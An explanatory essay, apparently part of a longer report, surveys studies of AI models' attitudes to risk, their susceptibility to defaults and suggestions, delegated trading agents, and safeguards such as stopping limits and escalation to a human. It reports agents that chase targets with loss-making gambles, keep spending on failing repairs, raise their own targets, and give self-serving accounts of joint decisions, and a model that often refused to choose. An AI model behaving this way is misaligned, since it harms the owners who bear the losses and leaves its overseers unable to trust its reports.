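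Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer generations of OpenAI's models were less risk-averse. They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and estimated the sure amount at which it would stop gambling. This switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral model that prefers the sure option in a tie would gamble when offered 9 and accept 10, so its switching point would be about 9.5.

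Other developers' models don't all follow this trend. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other frontier models, and Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more risk-neutral.

### From one question to a long task

A model's choices between simple bets may reveal little about its other decisions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models with lottery questions, surveys about their willingness to take risks, and requests for advice on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice was, but its lottery choices did not. Similarly, people's survey answers predicted which advice they preferred, while their lottery choices did not.

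One possible reason is that a lottery states the odds, so a capable model can calculate the answer. A career change, like most decisions in a long task, has no stated odds, which leaves more room for a general leaning toward caution or risk.

Fish and colleagues tested advice, so their results don't show how a model behaves after fifty steps of its own work. Sun and colleagues found that five of six models kept the same order of caution across three tasks, which suggests some general disposition, but those tasks didn't require an agent to recover from its own failures. The coding agents that used up their budgets on impossible repairs are more relevant, and no one could have identified them from their answers to lottery questions. The first premise therefore supports letting a model choose between two bets with known odds, but gives much less reason to let it run a portfolio for six months.

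### Consistency and the influence of defaults

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested the second premise by rewording the token question in 37 ways and adding 31 sentences that should make no difference, such as one stating that a financial adviser would review the answer. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Opus 5's moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's figures measure variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable, although the text describes it as more stable than the others. The figures for rewordings and added sentences leave out the most extreme fifth of the results, so a few of these changes to the prompt may have mattered even for the steadiest models.

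A model that ignores rewording can still follow cues in its surroundings. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), Cherep, Maes and Singh of MIT and Dartmouth had fourteen models play a game that people had already played. The player pays to see the prizes in several baskets and then chooses one basket.

In some rounds, the software offered a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% without the offer. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it every time. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so always choosing it didn't hurt their scores. The default raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179.

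Suggestions are a better test because the software picked the suggested basket at random. When a suggestion came after a first choice, people accepted it 25% of the time. Many models accepted it 42% to 77% of the time, and o3-mini 7%. Most models also scored lower than people in rounds with suggestions.

The strongest reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not differ detectably from people in how often they followed defaults or suggestions. This is a modest standard, because people followed the default so often. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. With medium reasoning, it accepted the default less often than people did, but each decision cost over 100 times as much.

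More reasoning does not help with every kind of cue. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents that operated a graphical interface chose a given product about half the time when nothing was preselected. Preselecting it raised the share to 92% without reasoning and 86% with a lot of reasoning. Social influence, however, had a stronger effect on the agents that reasoned more.

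These results also weaken the third premise. An agent that always accepts the preselected option is consistent, but its consistency benefits whoever designs the page. In a long project, continuing is often the default, so the same tendency could keep an agent working on a failing project even if past spending did not influence its choices.

An agent can also be consistent because it ignores differences that matter. Mikaelson and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol treated each scenario as a purely numerical bet and hardly responded to details such as legal constraints. Few owners would want an agent to treat a legal risk and a financial one alike just because the numbers match.

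### Whose attitude to risk

A consistent agent still needs some attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the right attitude depends on the agent's role. An agent that writes emails or arranges meetings in its user's name is a representative, so it should take the risks its user would take. An agent that only has to deliver a good result is more like a tool, and its developer might reasonably set its attitude. With retirement savings, for example, many people would choose the safe investment every time, and would very probably end up with less money than if an adviser had put some of it in shares.

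The answer also depends on why the user avoids risk. If they are cautious only because they expect caution to earn them more money, an agent that earns more by taking more risk has served them well. But if they also hate having their savings at risk, a reckless bet harms them even when it makes money.

Some attitudes to risk are too extreme to copy. A self-driving car should not imitate an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues for adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude when nobody knows the person's own.

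The agent also needs to know what its user can afford. Suppose that a bet has an even chance of winning $12,000 or losing $10,000, and that a user cares equally about equal percentage changes in their savings. The bet is then worth the same to them as a certain balance of

√(savings after a win × savings after a loss)

| Savings now | Equivalent certain balance | Better choice for this user |
|---|---|---|
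| $20,000 | √(32,000 × 10,000) ≈ $17,889 | Refuse |
| $200,000 | √(212,000 × 190,000) ≈ $200,699 | Accept |

A risk-neutral agent accepts in both cases because the bet gains $1,000 on average. An agent given its user's attitude to risk but not their savings can't determine whether it should accept the bet.

*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models giving investment advice relied mostly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely neglected age, income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. Investors tend to understate their risk tolerance after recent losses and overstate it when markets are rising, so an agent that follows their stated tolerance closely may sell after a fall and buy after a rise.

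An agent that copied what users do would adopt more of their biases. In the earlier example, a person whose money had fallen from $1,000 to $700 accepted a coin flip that they would have refused if they had treated $700 as their starting point. Marks and Vollberg describe a dilemma in which an agent that maximises expected value will make bets that loss-averse users find unacceptable, while one that copies its user's preferences will not choose rationally.

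The dilemma is less severe if the agent copies only the preferences that stay the same when the question is reworded. The user with $20,000 has a good reason to refuse the bet however it is described. A user who refuses when the question mentions losses, but accepts when it lists the possible final balances, has given conflicting answers to the same question. The agent cannot follow both, so it should show the user the conflict and ask again.

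Telling a model what attitude to take toward risk can backfire. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is whatever the item is worth to the bidder, regardless of their attitude to risk, so such instructions should not change the bids. Yet an instruction to be risk-averse lowered bids from an average of 2.7 below that value to 4.7 below it, and an instruction to seek risk made Claude bid 8.4 above it.

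A customer who doesn't tell an agent how much risk to take leaves that choice to the model, and models may differ. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT described itself as a moderately aggressive investor, Gemini as a moderate one and Llama as more conservative. A customer who picks a model for its price may therefore also be choosing an attitude to risk without knowing it.

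### When the agent has a target and the owner bears the losses

Even an agent that knows its owner's attitude to risk can act against the owner's interests if its only goal is to reach a target. In an earlier example, an agent that needed 100 units took a gamble that left its owner 14 units worse off on average. That agent was behind its target, but the same problem can arise from the first day.

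Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 at the start of each month and asks for a profit of $1,000. The agent can choose between two strategies:

| Strategy | Possible results | Chance of reaching the target | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 90% chance of +$1,000, 10% chance of −$10,000 | 90% | −$100 |
| Safe | +$50 for certain | 0% | +$50 |

The target favours the risky strategy, even though that strategy loses money on average. The strategy has a 53% chance of succeeding six months in a row and gaining $6,000, so a good record is weak evidence that the agent is trading well, and the owner cannot rely on profits to reveal the problem in time. The owner has to check how much the agent could have lost as well as how much it made.

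A dedicated account like Robinhood's limits the money an agent can trade with, but it does not change the agent's incentive to gamble with that money or stop an owner who is chasing losses from adding more.

### Two agents that share a decision

An owner might hope to restrain a bold agent by pairing it with a cautious one. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs in a foraging game. Players picked one of nine locations, and the higher ones offered more food but a greater risk of a predator. In the joint rounds, two players chose separately and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices.

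All 800 agents were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold. Like the 764 people who had played the game, partners moved toward each other. But among people the bold partner moved further, whereas among agents the cautious one did. Mixed pairs therefore took more risk than the average of what their members chose alone:

| Pair | Average of the two types' solo choices | Joint choice |
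|---|---|---|
| Bold and cautious | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Bold and neutral | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Neutral and cautious | 3.8 | 4.3 |

This was not clearly a mistake, because bold and cautious pairs earned about 15.9 points per round, more than either type earned alone. But the predator caught them 42% of the time, compared with 15% for cautious agents playing alone. An owner who added the cautious agent to prevent losses would therefore get less protection than they expected.

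People also responded to each other's moves, typically compromising after their partner had. Okada and colleagues detected no sign of this in the agents. The agents took slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures, but these judgments were not linked to how much they compromised. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of a joint decision.

The study tested one model with assigned personalities and did not pair people with agents, so the results may not apply more widely. But they fit the earlier experiment, in which two equal copies of o4-mini nearly always escalated their commitment to a failing division, so adding a second agent does not automatically provide a check on the first.

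### Advice instead of delegation

An owner can also keep the decision and ask a model for advice. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested whether this reduces people's errors. The study split 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States into four groups and had them answer questions. One group had no access to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a second could click to ask it, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth also had to consult it, but the model only encouraged them to reflect.

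In the sunk-cost question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. Some had paid the full $300 and others only a $30 deposit. Without the model, those who had paid in full were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid the deposit. The gap was 16 points among people who had to consult the model, and it did not shrink significantly in the other two groups.

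The 29 points probably overstate the sunk-cost effect. The library was the better choice for everyone, but people who had paid only a deposit had more to gain from switching, because keeping the hotel meant paying another $270 on the day of the meeting.

Another question bears more directly on how a loss affects the next decision. A taxi driver chooses a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time over one that makes them late 15% of the time. People without the model were 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the trip had gone badly than if it had gone well. Among people who had to consult the model, the gap was 10 points.

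The model's advice did not always help. In a question about magazine subscriptions, it made people more likely to choose an expensive option when it was listed beside a clearly worse one. The advice identified the sales trick but still used that comparison to recommend the expensive option. The benefits also did not last. When BIT removed the model and asked a new sunk-cost question, the groups did not differ significantly.

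Of the people who had to consult the model, 70% finished, compared with 94% of those without it. The people who stayed may have been more patient or careful, which could explain part of the improvement.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence for possible safeguards ranges from direct tests to inference from related results:

| Safeguard | Most relevant result | Strength of evidence |
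|---|---|---|
| Show both wordings | Changes of recommendation fell to roughly the level of random variation (Zhang and colleagues) | Tested on single questions |
| Fix the stakes in advance | Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games instead of 85% (Lee and colleagues) | Tested on older models in a gambling game |
| Set a stopping rule before work begins | Models often raised targets they had set themselves (Lee and colleagues) | Inferred |
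| Provide a route to a human | Average number of calls after an agent had enough evidence to stop fell from 39 to 17.5 (Chen and colleagues) | Tested on coding agents |
| Use a reviewer without the history | Gemma 3 12B changed its answer more often when it couldn't see it (Kumaran and colleagues) | Inferred |

Showing both wordings is harder in a long task, where the loss may be spread across many messages.

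Much of the benefit of fixed stakes in the gambling game came from agents stopping sooner, so the owner should also limit the total an agent can stake.

A stopping rule should reflect what failures reveal about the chance of success. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is able to repair a program at all, and that if it is able, each attempt succeeds 40% of the time. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

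0.4 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 1)

If a repair is worth $50 and each attempt costs $3, a fourth attempt is worthwhile because it has a 7.1% chance of success and is worth $3.55 on average. A fifth has a 4.6% chance and is worth only $2.29. The owner can therefore set a limit of four attempts before the work starts. This calculation does not include money already spent. Software outside the model should enforce the limit, since a model that can revise its target may also revise its stopping rule.

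A reviewer that hasn't seen the history cannot copy the pattern of earlier steps, but it may still accept the work too easily. When Li and colleagues gave agents another agent's failed code, none started again from the original. The reviewer also needs to know what the failures revealed, or it may recommend something that has already failed. A reasonable compromise is to give it the current state of the work, a short account of the evidence, and an estimate of the resources still needed, but not the full record or the resources already used.

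Letting an agent ask a human for help has the most direct support for long tasks, although some of Chen and colleagues' agents asked too early. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites a study in which agents worked well when they had a good plan and users stayed involved, but users easily lost trust in plans that only looked plausible. The human may also be biased. A manager who has already approved three rounds of spending has more reason to feel responsible for the project than the agent does, so a request for a fourth round should start with the cost of finishing and the value of the result.
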